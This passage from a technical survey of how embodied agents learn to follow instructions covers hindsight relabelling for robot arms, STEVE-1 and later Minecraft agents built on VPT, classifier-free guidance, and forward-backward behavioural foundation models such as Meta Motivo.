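and makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the robot learns nothing from them.

Xu and colleagues use relabelling when a group of eight attempts has an average reward below 0.8. They pick one failed attempt at random and give a vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model outputs "Nothing" if the robot never touched an object, and otherwise a short instruction for what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl". The model then scores all eight attempts against that instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for unclear cases. The robot trains on both the original group and the relabelled one.

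All eight attempts share an instruction because the advantage compares them with one another, and rewards for different tasks are not comparable. Suppose three of the eight attempts put the tape in the bowl. Their advantages are about 1.3 and those of the other five about −0.8, so the robot learns what distinguishes the successful attempts from the rest. Also, if each attempt had its own accurate description, each would score 1, and the advantages would all be zero again.

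The robot chose its actions under the instruction g, but the update trains it under another instruction, g′. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) corrects for this mismatch exactly by multiplying the ratios π(a | o, g′)/π(a | o, g) for every step up to the current one, where o is the observation. This worked well on rows of 16 bits, where an episode lasts at most 17 steps, but robot runs are far longer. Even if the ratio is 0.94 at every step, the product falls to 0.002 after 100 steps, and in Xu and colleagues' runs the median product was about 2 in a trillion. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step, which makes the update slightly biased but keeps it stable. The exact correction did worse than GRPO with no relabelling.

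On simulated LIBERO scenes with altered tasks, the relabelled version took 6 training steps to reach the level at which plain GRPO stops improving, while GRPO took about 30. Xu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on nine tasks and then had it practise a tenth, "put the green container in the bowl". At first the arm never succeeded and often grabbed the tape whatever the instruction was. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with relabelling and 22% without. This was one task on one robot, so the size of the gap may differ for other tasks and robots.

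Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that rewarding the robot for grabbing the tape would not strengthen the habit that stops it from obeying. When told to "close the microwave", the initial policy never succeeded and tended to handle a mug instead. Training with relabelling rewarded that behaviour under instructions that described it, such as "put the mug inside the microwave". The robot came to associate the habit with those instructions, and mug-handling in response to "close the microwave" fell to 0% as success at closing it rose to 94%. When Xu and colleagues repeated the training with the same runs and rewards but swapped the new instructions between groups, success was 0% instead of 94%, so the extra reward helped only when the instructions matched the behaviour.

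### What has to happen before relabelling can help

Relabelling can only attach words to something that occurred. Andrychowicz and colleagues at first could not train their arm to lift the box, and got it to work by starting half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that placing some of the targets on the table also worked. Xu and colleagues note that if a policy keeps repeating the same uninformative movement, there is little to relabel. But the agent's early chance behaviour does not have to include the requested one. The microwave policy had never closed the door, but it had opened the door and put things inside. Learning the words for these actions seems to have brought it close enough to closing the door to succeed once.

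The labeller also has to be able to detect the behaviour and describe it. Grigsby and colleagues' program recognises only the goals in its fixed vocabulary, so it would not record an agent in Crafter walling itself in for the night. Flamingo received only the last image of each run, which shows what the agent lifted but not what it did before that. Labellers that describe too much also cause problems. When Xu and colleagues removed the "Nothing" option, runs in which the robot only hovered near an object became false examples of success, and learning slowed.

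Relabelling is reliable when only the agent's actions are random, but it can mislead when their results are random too. In the bit-flipping problem, the agent reaches 1100 by luck, but the same flips will always lead there. Suppose instead that one chest in ten contains a diamond and the agent can't tell which. If the program picks out the runs that found one and relabels them "find a diamond", opening a chest appears to work every time in the training data, and the agent appears to have a skill when it was only lucky.

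Keeping the failures in the data reduces this error. Xu and colleagues' second step keeps them by scoring all eight attempts against the same instruction. Some of the bias remains because the instruction comes from an attempt that succeeded at it. In the chest example, that attempt is a guaranteed success and the other seven succeed 10% of the time, so the average success rate is 21% instead of 10%. Grigsby and colleagues did the opposite in a simple delivery game, relabelling every run as a complete success. Since every goal in the data was reached, the agent only had to predict when a goal would be reached, not whether it would be, and this made the policy harder to train.

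### How many attempts it takes

Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, asked how quickly an agent can learn if hindsight instructions are all it gets. In each of T rounds, the agent receives a situation s and an instruction x, and produces a response y, which may be a whole run. A teacher then gives an instruction that describes y. The agent never sees a reward or a correct response. Its score for the round is P(x | y, s), the probability that the teacher would describe what it did with the words of the original instruction. The regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score, added up over the rounds:

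Regret(T) = Σ [ max P(xₜ | y, sₜ) − P(xₜ | yₜ, sₜ) ]

where the maximum is over all possible responses y.

Their first result is negative. If there are K possible responses, for any learning algorithm there is a world in which the regret is at least √(KT)/8 with probability at least 9%. The world they construct has two instructions, A and B. The teacher labels every response A or B with equal probability, except for one response that gets the label A slightly more often. An agent told to do A should give that response, but it can only find it by trying the responses one after another and counting labels, because the labels for one response give no information about the others.

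Dividing by T gives the average shortfall per round, √(K/T)/8. To be reasonably sure of getting this below 0.01, an agent needs about 156 rounds for every possible response. If a response is a run of ten moves with four options each, there are about a million possible responses, so the agent would need about 160 million rounds. Each further move multiplies that number by four.

The second result shows that structure can remove this dependence on K. Misra and colleagues assume that the teacher's probabilities have the form

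P(x | y, s) = f(x) · g(y, s)

where f turns the instruction into a list of d numbers, g does the same for the response in its situation, and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. If d is small, a label for one response says something about all the others with similar features. Their algorithm, LORIL, estimates f from the labels so far and picks the response with the highest estimated score plus a bonus for uncertainty, so that it keeps trying unfamiliar behaviour. Its regret grows roughly as √T, with a factor that depends on d and not on the number of possible responses. The average shortfall therefore shrinks towards zero even when the agent can never try more than a sliver of what it could do.

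The guarantee holds only if the agent knows g from the start, f belongs to a known family of functions, and the features are bounded. Knowing g is a strong requirement, because the agent must already be able to describe its own behaviour in the terms that matter to the teacher, leaving it only to learn which words go with which terms. LORIL must also find the best of all possible responses in every round, and Misra and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently when there are exponentially many. In a small test that satisfied the assumptions, LORIL had 12.3% less regret than the next best method. Its margin was 4.8% in a second test, where the agent had to pick the image that fits a description, the probabilities did not have the assumed form, and the researchers learned g from unlabelled images.

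The teacher's descriptions define success. An agent with zero regret does what the teacher would describe using the words of the instruction, so if the teacher calls a chair a "table", the agent will bring a chair when asked for a table.

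## VPT and STEVE-1: a Minecraft imitator before and after it learned to take instructions

Hindsight relabelling can only attach words to things an agent already does, and VPT already does many things in Minecraft. It learned to play by imitating about 70,000 hours of online video, but it can't follow instructions. OpenAI tried to add this ability by training VPT further on what players say in their videos, with weak results. A year later, a group in Toronto used relabelling to turn VPT into STEVE-1, which follows short instructions fairly well. Both attempts started from versions of the same imitator, so together they show how much of an agent's skill can be used on command and what training that requires.

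### What VPT does unasked

A video shows what the player saw, but behavioural cloning also needs the keys the player pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used a second network to fill in the missing keys. They paid contractors to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They then trained the second network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, since a block breaking a moment later shows that the player was hitting it. On held-out recordings, the network got 90.6% of keypresses right. The researchers used it to label the 70,000 hours of video, then trained VPT to predict each action from past frames alone. The largest version has half a billion parameters and took about nine days to train on 720 graphics processors.

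VPT plays with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does, and acts 20 times a second. Getting one log from a tree takes about 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that acts at random will practically never get one. VPT learned to get logs without any reward. When Baker and colleagues let it play for an hour at a time, it chopped trees, turned the logs into planks and sometimes turned the planks into a crafting table. It also picked flowers and made dye from them, hunted animals, killed zombies, took items from village chests, and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under its feet. It did some of these things rarely, averaging 0.19 crafting tables per hour compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

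These rates don't reliably show what the network has learned. Baker and colleagues trained VPT in three sizes, and the smallest did best when left to play, even making a few wooden tools. After further training on recordings of contractors building houses, the order reversed and the largest did best. The researchers suspect that the larger networks were fitted too closely to the look of online videos, which may differ from that of the game engine used in the tests, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

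A reinforcement learning experiment also suggests that VPT has skills it rarely shows. The researchers rewarded a version of VPT for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, and penalised it for acting too differently from the pretrained network. It learned to make diamond tools, which can take a proficient person more than 20 minutes. A version trained without the penalty learned to collect only the four items it could already make before the rewards began. Baker and colleagues think this version forgot its other skills before it had used them to earn any reward. The successful version still took no instructions and pursued the same list of items in every game.

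### Players' commentary as instructions

People who record themselves playing often say what they are about to do, such as chop some trees to make an axe. About 17,000 hours of VPT's videos had closed captions, and in an appendix Baker and colleagues describe using these as instructions. They cut the videos into 30-second stretches and paired every frame in a stretch with the same text, which was all the captions from that stretch plus the line before and the line after. A language model converted the text into a list of 4,096 numbers. A small new network processed this list, and its output was added to VPT's internal representation of each frame. They fine-tuned a 220-million-parameter version of VPT on the captioned videos.

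The VPT paper tested this by giving the agent one of seven sentences, such as "I'm going to chop wood", and running 1,000 five-minute episodes with each. The agent travelled significantly farther with the sentences about exploring and finding water. It gathered more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned that material, and also gathered a lot of dirt when the sentence was about digging. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences over so many episodes, so the text had a real instruction effect on these behaviours.

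But text instructions could not elicit much of what VPT does spontaneously. The researchers failed to steer the agent towards gathering flowers or hunting animals, although the larger VPT model had done both without instructions. They note that both are less common in the early game than gathering dirt, wood or seeds, and that hunting is also harder. When they told the agent to build a house, they watched videos of its play and were not convinced that it took more steps towards building one than it did under the other instructions.

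In the crafting test, the researchers put the agent in front of an open crafting window with materials and told it which item to make. The text had no significant effect on what the agent made, and it tended to craft whatever players usually craft next with those materials. If it had enough for a stone pickaxe and the text asked for a weaker wooden one, it often made the stone one. The agent could take instructions and knew how to craft, but its behavioural prior determined what it made.

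The training data explains much of this. Each caption covers 600 consecutive actions, and players often talk about something other than what they are doing. The frames are already a good guide to the next action, especially in a crafting window, because most players make tools in roughly the same order. A network that ignores the caption therefore predicts actions nearly as well as one that uses it. Lian and colleagues found the same problem in robot data. Baker and colleagues concluded that their agent was somewhat steerable, but too weakly to be of practical use.

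### STEVE-1's two parts

Lifshitz and colleagues avoided needing thousands of hours of captions by building STEVE-1 in two parts. The first is a policy that takes a short video clip as its goal. The second, which they call the prior, turns a written instruction into the kind of goal the policy can use. (This prior is unrelated to the behavioural prior.) They borrowed the design from DALL·E 2, an OpenAI system that creates pictures from text in two similar stages.

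Both parts rely on MineCLIP, a network that other researchers had trained on Minecraft videos from the web and their transcripts. MineCLIP converts a text, or a clip of 16 frames, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to texts and clips that belong together. Write y for the instruction, z for the embedding of a goal clip and τ for the resulting trajectory. Then

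p(τ, z | y) = p(z | y) p(τ | z)

The translator supplies the first factor by sampling a plausible clip embedding, z, for the instruction, and the policy supplies the second. To give VPT a goal input, Lifshitz and colleagues multiplied z by a matrix of new weights and added the result to VPT's representation of each frame, much as OpenAI had done with captions. Unlike OpenAI's version, their policy could learn from recordings with no accompanying text, because any stretch of recorded play ends in a clip that can serve as its goal.

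These goals are produced by a method called packed hindsight relabelling. The training program takes 640 steps, or 32 seconds, of play and picks moments at random intervals of 15 to 200 steps. If the first three moments are steps 120, 165 and 345, then steps 1 to 120 get the clip ending at step 120 as their goal, steps 121 to 165 get the clip ending at step 165, and steps 166 to 345 get the clip ending at step 345. The network then learns by behavioural cloning to predict each recorded action from the frames so far and the current goal. Ordinary relabelling would give each run one substitute goal at a time. Packing several goals into one sequence lets the policy practise switching goals, which it needs to do when a user changes the instruction mid-game.

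The recordings amounted to 54 million frames, about a month of play. Contractors produced 39 million of them while building houses or working towards a diamond pickaxe, and the researchers generated the rest with VPT agents. To get more sudden changes of activity, they switched at random between two versions of VPT during an episode and sometimes turned the agent to face a new direction.

Only the translator needed text, and it needed little. The researchers labelled about 2,000 clips by hand, each less than a second long, for a total of under half an hour of play. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, for another 8,000 instructions, and used MineCLIP to find the five best-matching clips for each of the 10,000 texts, which gave them 50,000 more text-clip pairs. Many of the matched clips showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, and the researchers had noticed that STEVE-1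 avoided breaking blocks when given such a clip as its goal. They therefore took each clip from eight steps later, when the block was more likely to be gone.

Training STEVE-1 cost about $60, the price of renting a machine with eight GPUs for 12 hours in May 2023. That figure excludes the cost of training VPT, which OpenAI had already paid. The reinforcement learning version of VPT, which was the best starting point for STEVE-1, had alone taken six days on 80 GPUs and more than 56,000 CPUs.

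### Classifier-free guidance

Even with a goal input and relabelled training data, the policy often ignored its goal and did what VPT would have done anyway. Lifshitz and colleagues dealt with this through classifier-free guidance, another technique from image generation, which DeepMind later used in SIMA as well. During training they removed the goal 10% of the time, so that the same network also learned to act without one. When the agent plays, the program runs the network twice at each step, with and without the goal. Each run gives every action a logit, a raw score that the program later converts into a probability. It then combines the two:

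logits = (1 + λ) × conditional − λ × unconditional

Here λ is a number the user chooses. Suppose the instruction is "dig" and the agent is standing next to a tree. With the instruction, the network gives chopping a logit of 1.0 and digging 0.8. Without it, chopping gets 1.5 and digging 0.2. The instruction moves both logits in the right direction, but with λ = 0 the formula returns the conditional logits, and chopping still has the higher one. With λ = 5, chopping gets 6 × 1.0 − 5 × 1.5 = −1.5 and digging gets 6 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = 3.8, so the agent digs.

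In terms of Bayes' rule, guidance leaves the behavioural prior as it is and raises the other factor, how well an action fits the instruction, to a higher power:

guided probability of a ∝ p(a | o) × p(g | o, a)^(1 + λ)

where o is what the agent has observed and g is the goal. In the earlier example, where the old task was 20 times as likely and the new one fitted the instruction 5 times as well, the agent did the new task 20% of the time. With λ = 1 the factor of 5 becomes 25, and the share rises to 56%. With λ = 2 it becomes 125, and the share rises to 86%.

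The formula can only strengthen an effect that the instruction already has on the network's scores. If the instruction has no effect, the two terms cancel and every value of λ gives the same behaviour. Guidance might therefore have helped OpenAI's captioned agent gather more wood, but it would have done little in the crafting window if the text barely changed the scores there.

Too much guidance also hurts performance. STEVE-1 gathered the most dirt and wood with λ between about 5 and 7, and less beyond that. This is probably because a high λ favours any action that the instruction makes relatively more probable, even a bad one. Suppose opening the inventory gets −2.0 with the instruction and −3.0 without, making it a poor choice either way. With λ = 5 it still scores less than digging, but with λ = 8 it scores 6.0 against 5.6 for digging, so the agent opens its inventory.

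### How far the instructions changed what it did

Lifshitz and colleagues compared STEVE-1 with a version of VPT that got no instructions. Given a suitable text instruction, STEVE-1 gathered 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood, and travelled 4.3 times as far. Given an unrelated instruction, it gathered less of an item than VPT did without instructions. This rules out the possibility that STEVE-1 had simply learned to gather more of everything.

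These multiples depend heavily on the baseline. VPT hardly ever picks up dirt unprompted, so 75 times as much may still be only a few dozen blocks, whereas it gathers wood anyway. The measurements are also rougher than OpenAI's. STEVE-1 was tested on each instruction in ten episodes of two and a half minutes, compared with 1,000 episodes of five minutes for the captioned VPT. But even in episodes half as long, STEVE-1 gathered 3.3 times as much dirt and 4.4 times as much wood as the captioned VPT had when asked for them.

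Guidance accounts for much of the difference. With it, STEVE-1 gathered 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds as without it, and travelled 1.7 times as far. Dividing STEVE-1's gains over VPT by these figures suggests that without guidance it would have gathered about ten times as much dirt as VPT did unprompted, but about as many seeds and only a third as much wood. This calculation is rough, since the two sets of tests may not have used the same prompts. But it suggests that with relabelling alone, instructions had a fairly weak effect on some behaviours, and that guidance strengthened this effect enough to make it useful.

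Counting items covers only a few behaviours, so the researchers also gave STEVE-1 video goals for 11 activities, such as digging, swimming and looking at the sky. They watched the recordings and noted how often it did each activity under each goal. This is close to an ideal test of commanded skill, because it also shows what the agent did under the wrong goals. The matching goal gave the best result in all but three cases. In those, the agent broke wood more than leaves, explored more than it swam, and swam more than it went underwater. These are confusions between related activities, which suggests that the goals steered the agent roughly but not precisely. Similarly, a clip of someone punching a cow could lead STEVE-1 to punch whichever animal was nearest.

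### The effect of wording

STEVE-1's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The table shows the average number of dirt blocks it collected with each of five prompts.

| Prompt | Dirt collected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
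| "get dirt" plus four similar phrases, such as "dig hole" and "gather a ton of dirt" | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

STEVE-1 collected 8.5 more blocks of dirt when told "get dirt" than when told "break a flower", and 26 more when given the longer prompt. A tester who had tried only "get dirt" would have credited the agent with about a third of what it could do on command. The repetition in the longer prompt would tell a person nothing new, but it probably produces an embedding closer to those of clips in which a player digs up a lot of dirt. Similar prompts raised the amount of wood by a factor of 1.6 and the number of seeds by 3.3. Lifshitz and colleagues found these prompts by stringing together related terms, as people do with image generators, so better ones may well exist.

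STEVE-1 also often did better with a video clip as its goal than with text. The policy is the same in both cases, so part of the failure on text must come from the words or the translator. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest that the translator may lose part of the meaning, and that a clip is more precise than a phrase.

To test held-out words, they deleted every training instruction that contained "dirt" or "dig", about 10% of the total, and retrained the translator. STEVE-1 still dug holes and collected dirt when told to, though performance dropped slightly across all tasks. The researchers attribute this success to MineCLIP, which had been trained on a very wide range of videos and captions. Those almost certainly included both words, so the test shows that the translator can convey the meaning of words missing from its own training data, but not that the whole system can understand a word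 that none of its parts were trained on.

### Asking for one step at a time

STEVE-1 almost never succeeded when asked directly to build a tower or make wooden planks. Lifshitz and colleagues then split each task into two steps of 1,500 actions, asking for dirt before a tower and logs before planks. Success rose to 50% for towers and 70% for planks. The goals in this experiment were video clips, so the translator caused neither the failures nor the successes.

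The agent could therefore already do every step but lacked the order in which to do them. An agent that starts with empty hands can't build a tower, and a clip of a tower going up doesn't show that it must fetch dirt first. Packed relabelling also never gave the policy a goal more than 200 steps away, which is ten seconds of play. Gathering enough dirt and then building with it takes longer than that. Performance fell when the researchers raised the limit to 300 or 400 steps. Actions that far from a goal often have little to do with it, so the longer stretches added noise.

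STEVE-1 showed a few signs of planning late in training. After 60 million frames, it sometimes gathered logs and then built a small tower when asked only for the tower. Lifshitz and colleagues think this happened because the goal clip showed a tower made of logs.

Chaining makes an agent more useful, but the user has to know that planks come from logs and decide when to change the prompt. Each step can also fail, and if both steps worked 70% of the time independently, the chain would work only about half the time. Lifshitz and colleagues proposed having a language model write the steps instead of the user, and later agents do this. *Optimus-2*, for instance, combines a planner based on a large language model with a policy trained on 25,000 videos of eight basic tasks.

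### Did the skills come from pretraining?

Lifshitz and colleagues believe that most of what STEVE-1 can do comes from VPT, since the extra training used only about 1% as much computation. To test this, they took four networks, one with random weights and three from different versions of VPT, and gave them the same additional training on 100 million frames. They then gave each network video goals.

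The network that started from random weights learned to collect dirt on request fairly well, but unlike the pretrained networks, it couldn't find trees and chop them down. The network that became best at following requests was the one OpenAI had already trained with reinforcement learning on a fixed list of items, with the goal of making a diamond pickaxe. It was also better at crafting.

The comparison is stronger because even the network that started from random weights could copy some of VPT's behaviour, since about a quarter of the training frames came from VPT agents. It still failed to chop trees, so for this skill at least, a month of recordings was not enough without pretraining.

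It is less clear what the pretraining contributed. VPT may already have had a complete tree-chopping skill that only needed a goal to trigger it. Or it may have had good vision and steady mouse control, which made it easy to learn tree-chopping from the new recordings, since the contractors chopped trees too. We can't distinguish these explanations with this test, because an advantage after more training doesn't show which part of the old network was useful. Fine-tuning the hide-and-seek agents left the same uncertainty about what they knew. VPT chops trees unasked, which favours the first explanation for wood. The evidence is weaker for crafting and rarer activities.

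STEVE-1's training results are slight evidence against the idea that goals merely switched on skills VPT already had. Given a relevant goal, STEVE-1 collected roughly the same amount of wood and dirt throughout its first 60 million or so frames of training, just over one pass through the data, and then the amount began to rise quickly. But a network that already had the skills might also need that long to learn what the goals meant. A cleaner experiment would freeze all of VPT's weights and train only the new goal input, so that anything the agent did on command would have to rely on abilities it already had.

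GROOT shows that an agent can learn to follow goals in Minecraft without starting from a model like VPT, which imitates players without being given a goal. Cai and colleagues trained GROOT from random weights, and its instruction is a video of the whole task, longer than the clips STEVE-1 takes. Ten players compared recordings of GROOT, STEVE-1, VPT and experienced human players on 30 tasks. GROOT's rating was 150 points above that of the best earlier agent, equivalent to winning about 70% of comparisons. It was particularly strong at building and using tools, where the last frames of a clip show little of the procedure. STEVE-1 was still better at crafting when its goals were video clips. GROOT differs from STEVE-1 in its architecture, its data and its kind of goal, so its success does not show where STEVE-1's skills came from.

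### Later Minecraft agents

More recent agents start from a vision-language model instead of VPT. In *JARVIS-VLA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about Minecraft, describe images of the game and point out objects in them. They then trained it to imitate recorded play under written instructions. On a set of common tasks, it succeeded 88% of the time at mining, compared with 54% for STEVE-1. The respective rates were 95% and 38% for killing animals and monsters, 77% and 57% for crafting, and 70% and 33% for smelting.

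This gap is hard to interpret for two reasons. Li and colleagues had fine-tuned their model on more than 100 recordings of each task in the test, so the instructions were not new to it. And a version of VPT that receives no instruction scored 33%, 44%, 41% and 5% on the same tasks, doing slightly better than STEVE-1 on killing. A player in the same situation would do many of these tasks anyway, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well an agent follows instructions.

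*OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger benchmark, with more than 800 tasks designed and checked by hand. Before pressing any keys, its agent writes an intermediate step, such as "approach the sheep" with the sheep's position on the screen. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same benchmark for CrossHA, which learns when to write such a step and when to press keys directly. The team trained CrossHA on just 30 of the tasks with GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at one instruction. The table gives their reported results in percent.

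| Agent | Mining | Combat | Crafting | Average | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (takes no instruction) | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 20.7 |
| STEVE-1 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| JARVIS-VLA | 30.0 | 18.5 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 63.8 |
| OpenHA | 30.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 31.5 | 62.8 |
| CrossHA | 40.0 | 45.1 | 78.8 | 54.6 | 58.7 |

The first two rows show that on this wide range of tasks, STEVE-1 scored only 1.5 points higher than an agent that gets no instructions, and did not complete more of them. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop from its earlier scores to the narrow set of tasks on which researchers used to train and test such agents. STEVE-1 follows requests for dirt, wood and seeds well, but these are a small part of what a player might ask for.

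CrossHA's average is far higher than that of any other agent in the table, but it completed slightly fewer of the tasks at least once than JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA did. Its training seems to have made it much more reliable at tasks within its reach without adding many new ones. Small differences in the last column mean little, though, because an agent that gets more attempts at a task has more chances to complete it once. In a separate test, CrossHA succeeded at 68.8% of attempts on the 30 tasks used in its reinforcement learning and 49.1% on other tasks, some of which may well have been in its earlier imitation training. The second figure is the safer measure of its general ability. The two sets of results agree on mining and crafting, but combat success is 45.1% in one and 28.4% in the other, and the ten combat tasks it practised could hardly explain so large a gap.

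CraftJarvis, a team based mainly at Peking University, built the benchmark as well as GROOT and the last three agents in the table, so independent tests would be welcome. Even so, 49.1% on such a varied set of tasks is a large improvement on STEVE-1, though the agent still fails about half the time.

Crafting has changed the most. Text had no visible effect on VPT's crafting, but crafting is now CrossHA's best category, at 78.8%. An agent could hardly reach that score across many different items by always making whatever players usually make next, unless each test supplied only the materials for the requested item. In that case, the agent could infer the item from its inventory and succeed without reading the instruction. The right way to check, which Baker and colleagues had already found in 2022, is to give the agent enough materials for a stone pickaxe and ask it for a wooden one.

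## Behavioural foundation models: skills the policy has but the prompt does not select

People had to find STEVE-1's better prompts by trial and error. A computer can search for a behavioural foundation model's prompts, because each prompt is a vector of numbers, z. The model trains without rewards or instructions and learns a family of policies, π_z, one for each z in a certain range. When a user later specifies a task, a short calculation converts it into a z, and the model follows π_z without further training.

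If the agent then does badly, either the family contains no policy that does the task well, or it contains one that the calculation failed to pick. Searching other values of z can reveal the second case.

### How a reward becomes a vector

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced the forward-backward method, which many of these models use. It separates where a policy leads from how much a user wants to be there. Let M(s, a, s′) be the number of steps the agent can expect to spend in situation s′ if it takes action a in situation s and then follows π_z, with later steps counting for less. No reward appears in M. If a user then specifies a reward r, the value of the action is

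Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

with the sum running over all situations s′. A table of M for every policy would be impossibly large, so two networks approximate it. Each outputs a list of d numbers, where d is often 50 or 100:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

F, the forward network, summarises what will follow an action. B, the backward network, summarises how the agent can get to a situation. The share of the training data that shows situation s′ is ρ(s′), and the dot again means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up. Putting this into the formula for Q gives

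Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · E[r(s) B(s)]

where E is the average over the training data. The reward now affects only the second factor, and the method uses that factor as z:

z = E[r(s) B(s)]

π_z(s) = the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z

So z both summarises the reward and selects the policy. F(s, a, z) · z is the value of taking action a in state s and then following π_z, and π_z always takes the action with the highest value. A policy is optimal if it always takes the best action according to its own correct values. Touati and Ollivier prove that if F and B are exact, π_z is optimal for any bounded reward, and that otherwise the possible loss grows in proportion to the error in F and B.

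Training needs only recorded steps. The program draws a random z, a step from s to the next situation, and another recorded situation s′. It then adjusts F and B so that their estimate of the time the agent will spend in s′, counted from s, agrees with their estimate counted from the next situation.

Consider a robot in a house, with d = 2. The charger and the front door each account for 10% of the recorded situations. B is (1, 0) at the charger, (0, 1) at the door and (0, 0) everywhere else. A user who wants the robot at the charger sets a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

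1. The program computes z = 0.1 × 1 × (1, 0) = (0.1, 0).
2. The robot comes to a fork. The forward network outputs (60, 10) for going left and (20, 50) for going right.
3. The values are 60 × 0.1 = 6 for left and 20 × 0.1 = 2 for right, so the robot goes left.

Another user wants the robot at the door but away from the charger, and sets rewards of 1 for the door and −1 for the charger. Now z is (−0.1, 0.1). The outputs of F change too, because the robot will follow a different policy after the fork. If F outputs (40, 20) for left and (5, 60) for right, the values are −2 and 5.5, and the robot goes right. Touati and Ollivier compose requests similarly, by subtracting the B vectors of forbidden states from that of the target.

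A third user wants the robot at the window. B is (0, 0) there, so z is (0, 0) and every action has a value of zero, even if the robot passes the window all day. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. A larger d lets the method represent more kinds of reward.

### Meta Motivo: prompts for a simulated body

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a simulated human figure with 23 movable body parts. Such a body falls over easily, so an agent that explores at random collects little useful data, and the plain forward-backward method tends to produce a few poor policies. The researchers therefore added 8,902 unlabelled motion-capture clips, about 29 hours of people moving in ways such as walking and dancing. Another network learned to distinguish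 the clips from the agent's own movements, and training favoured movements that this network classified as human. The resulting model, Meta Motivo, trained for 30 million steps, or about 12 days of movement.

A user can prompt Meta Motivo with a reward, a target pose or a motion, and B turns each prompt into a z. For a reward, z is the average of r(s) B(s) over stored situations. For a target pose, z is B of that pose. For a motion, z is the average of B over the situations in a clip. To follow a long clip closely, the program keeps recomputing z from the next short stretch. The table compares Meta Motivo with agents trained separately for each reward, pose or motion.

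| Prompt | Measure | Meta Motivo | Separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Average total reward on 45 tasks | 151.7 | 249.7 |
| Target pose | Share of attempts that reached the pose, over 50 poses | 48% | 98% |
| Motion | Share of 990 held-out clips followed to the end | 83% | 94% |

A larger version, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, raised these results to 179.9, 66% and 84%.

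The gap in reward overstates how often Meta Motivo failed to do what the user wanted. Fifty people watched clips of both kinds of agent on the reward tasks and judged that the two succeeded about equally often. They found Meta Motivo's movements more natural in 83% of comparisons and the other agent's in 4%. A reward for moving forward at a certain speed, for instance, doesn't depend on what the arms do, and Meta Motivo learned such details from the motion-capture data.

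Tirinzoni and colleagues did not measure how often the figure takes up a pose or performs a motion when the prompt asks for a different one. For motions, this rate is almost certainly low, except perhaps for clips in which the person barely moves. The figure would not closely follow a particular dance from start to finish by accident, so the prompt probably accounts for most of the 83%.

### Searching for a better z

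In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether the family contains better policies than the one the calculation selects. They took four kinds of behavioural foundation model, including the one behind Meta Motivo, and kept the trained policy fixed. They searched for a better z on 64 reward tasks, 45 for the humanoid and 19 for simpler bodies such as a two-legged walker. Each search started from the z that the usual calculation produced.

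Their more reliable method, LoLA, repeats three steps:

1. It puts the agent in a starting situation, which may be one from earlier in the search.
2. It draws five values of z near the current one, and has the agent act from that same situation with each of them for a fixed number of steps, between 50 and 250.
3. It compares the reward for each z with the average for the other four, and moves the current z towards those that did better.

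LoLA does this for two starting situations before each move. The reward in the third step includes the original model's estimate of later reward. The other method, ReLA, uses the new experience to train a small network that corrects the model's value estimates, then adjusts z to increase the corrected value.

After 20 episodes, LoLA had increased the reward by about 10% on the simpler bodies and about 40% on the humanoid. Each humanoid episode lasts 300 steps, so 20 episodes are 6,000 steps, or a little over three minutes of movement. Over the full 300 episodes, the two methods achieved gains of 10–30% and 40–50%. Sikchi and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds and averaged the scores over 50 evaluation episodes, so a few lucky attempts are unlikely to explain the gains. But they chose the search settings that worked best across these tasks, so the gains may be somewhat larger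 than they would be on new tasks.

Adjusting all the policy's weights instead of z worked much worse. On the humanoid, every method that did this erased the agent's skills within a few training steps, and the agent did not quickly recover them.

LoLA has to return the agent to earlier situations, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a real robot. ReLA doesn't need this, but its performance on the simpler bodies fell before it rose, mainly in the task of moving a point through a maze. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applied the forward-backward approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. It uses the same three kinds of prompt and adapts in only a few trials.

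### Why it matters that the policy stayed fixed

Write J(z) for the reward that π_z can expect on a task, z₀ for the vector from the usual calculation, and z₁ for the one the search found. Then

J(z₁) − J(z₀) ≤ max J(z) − J(z₀)

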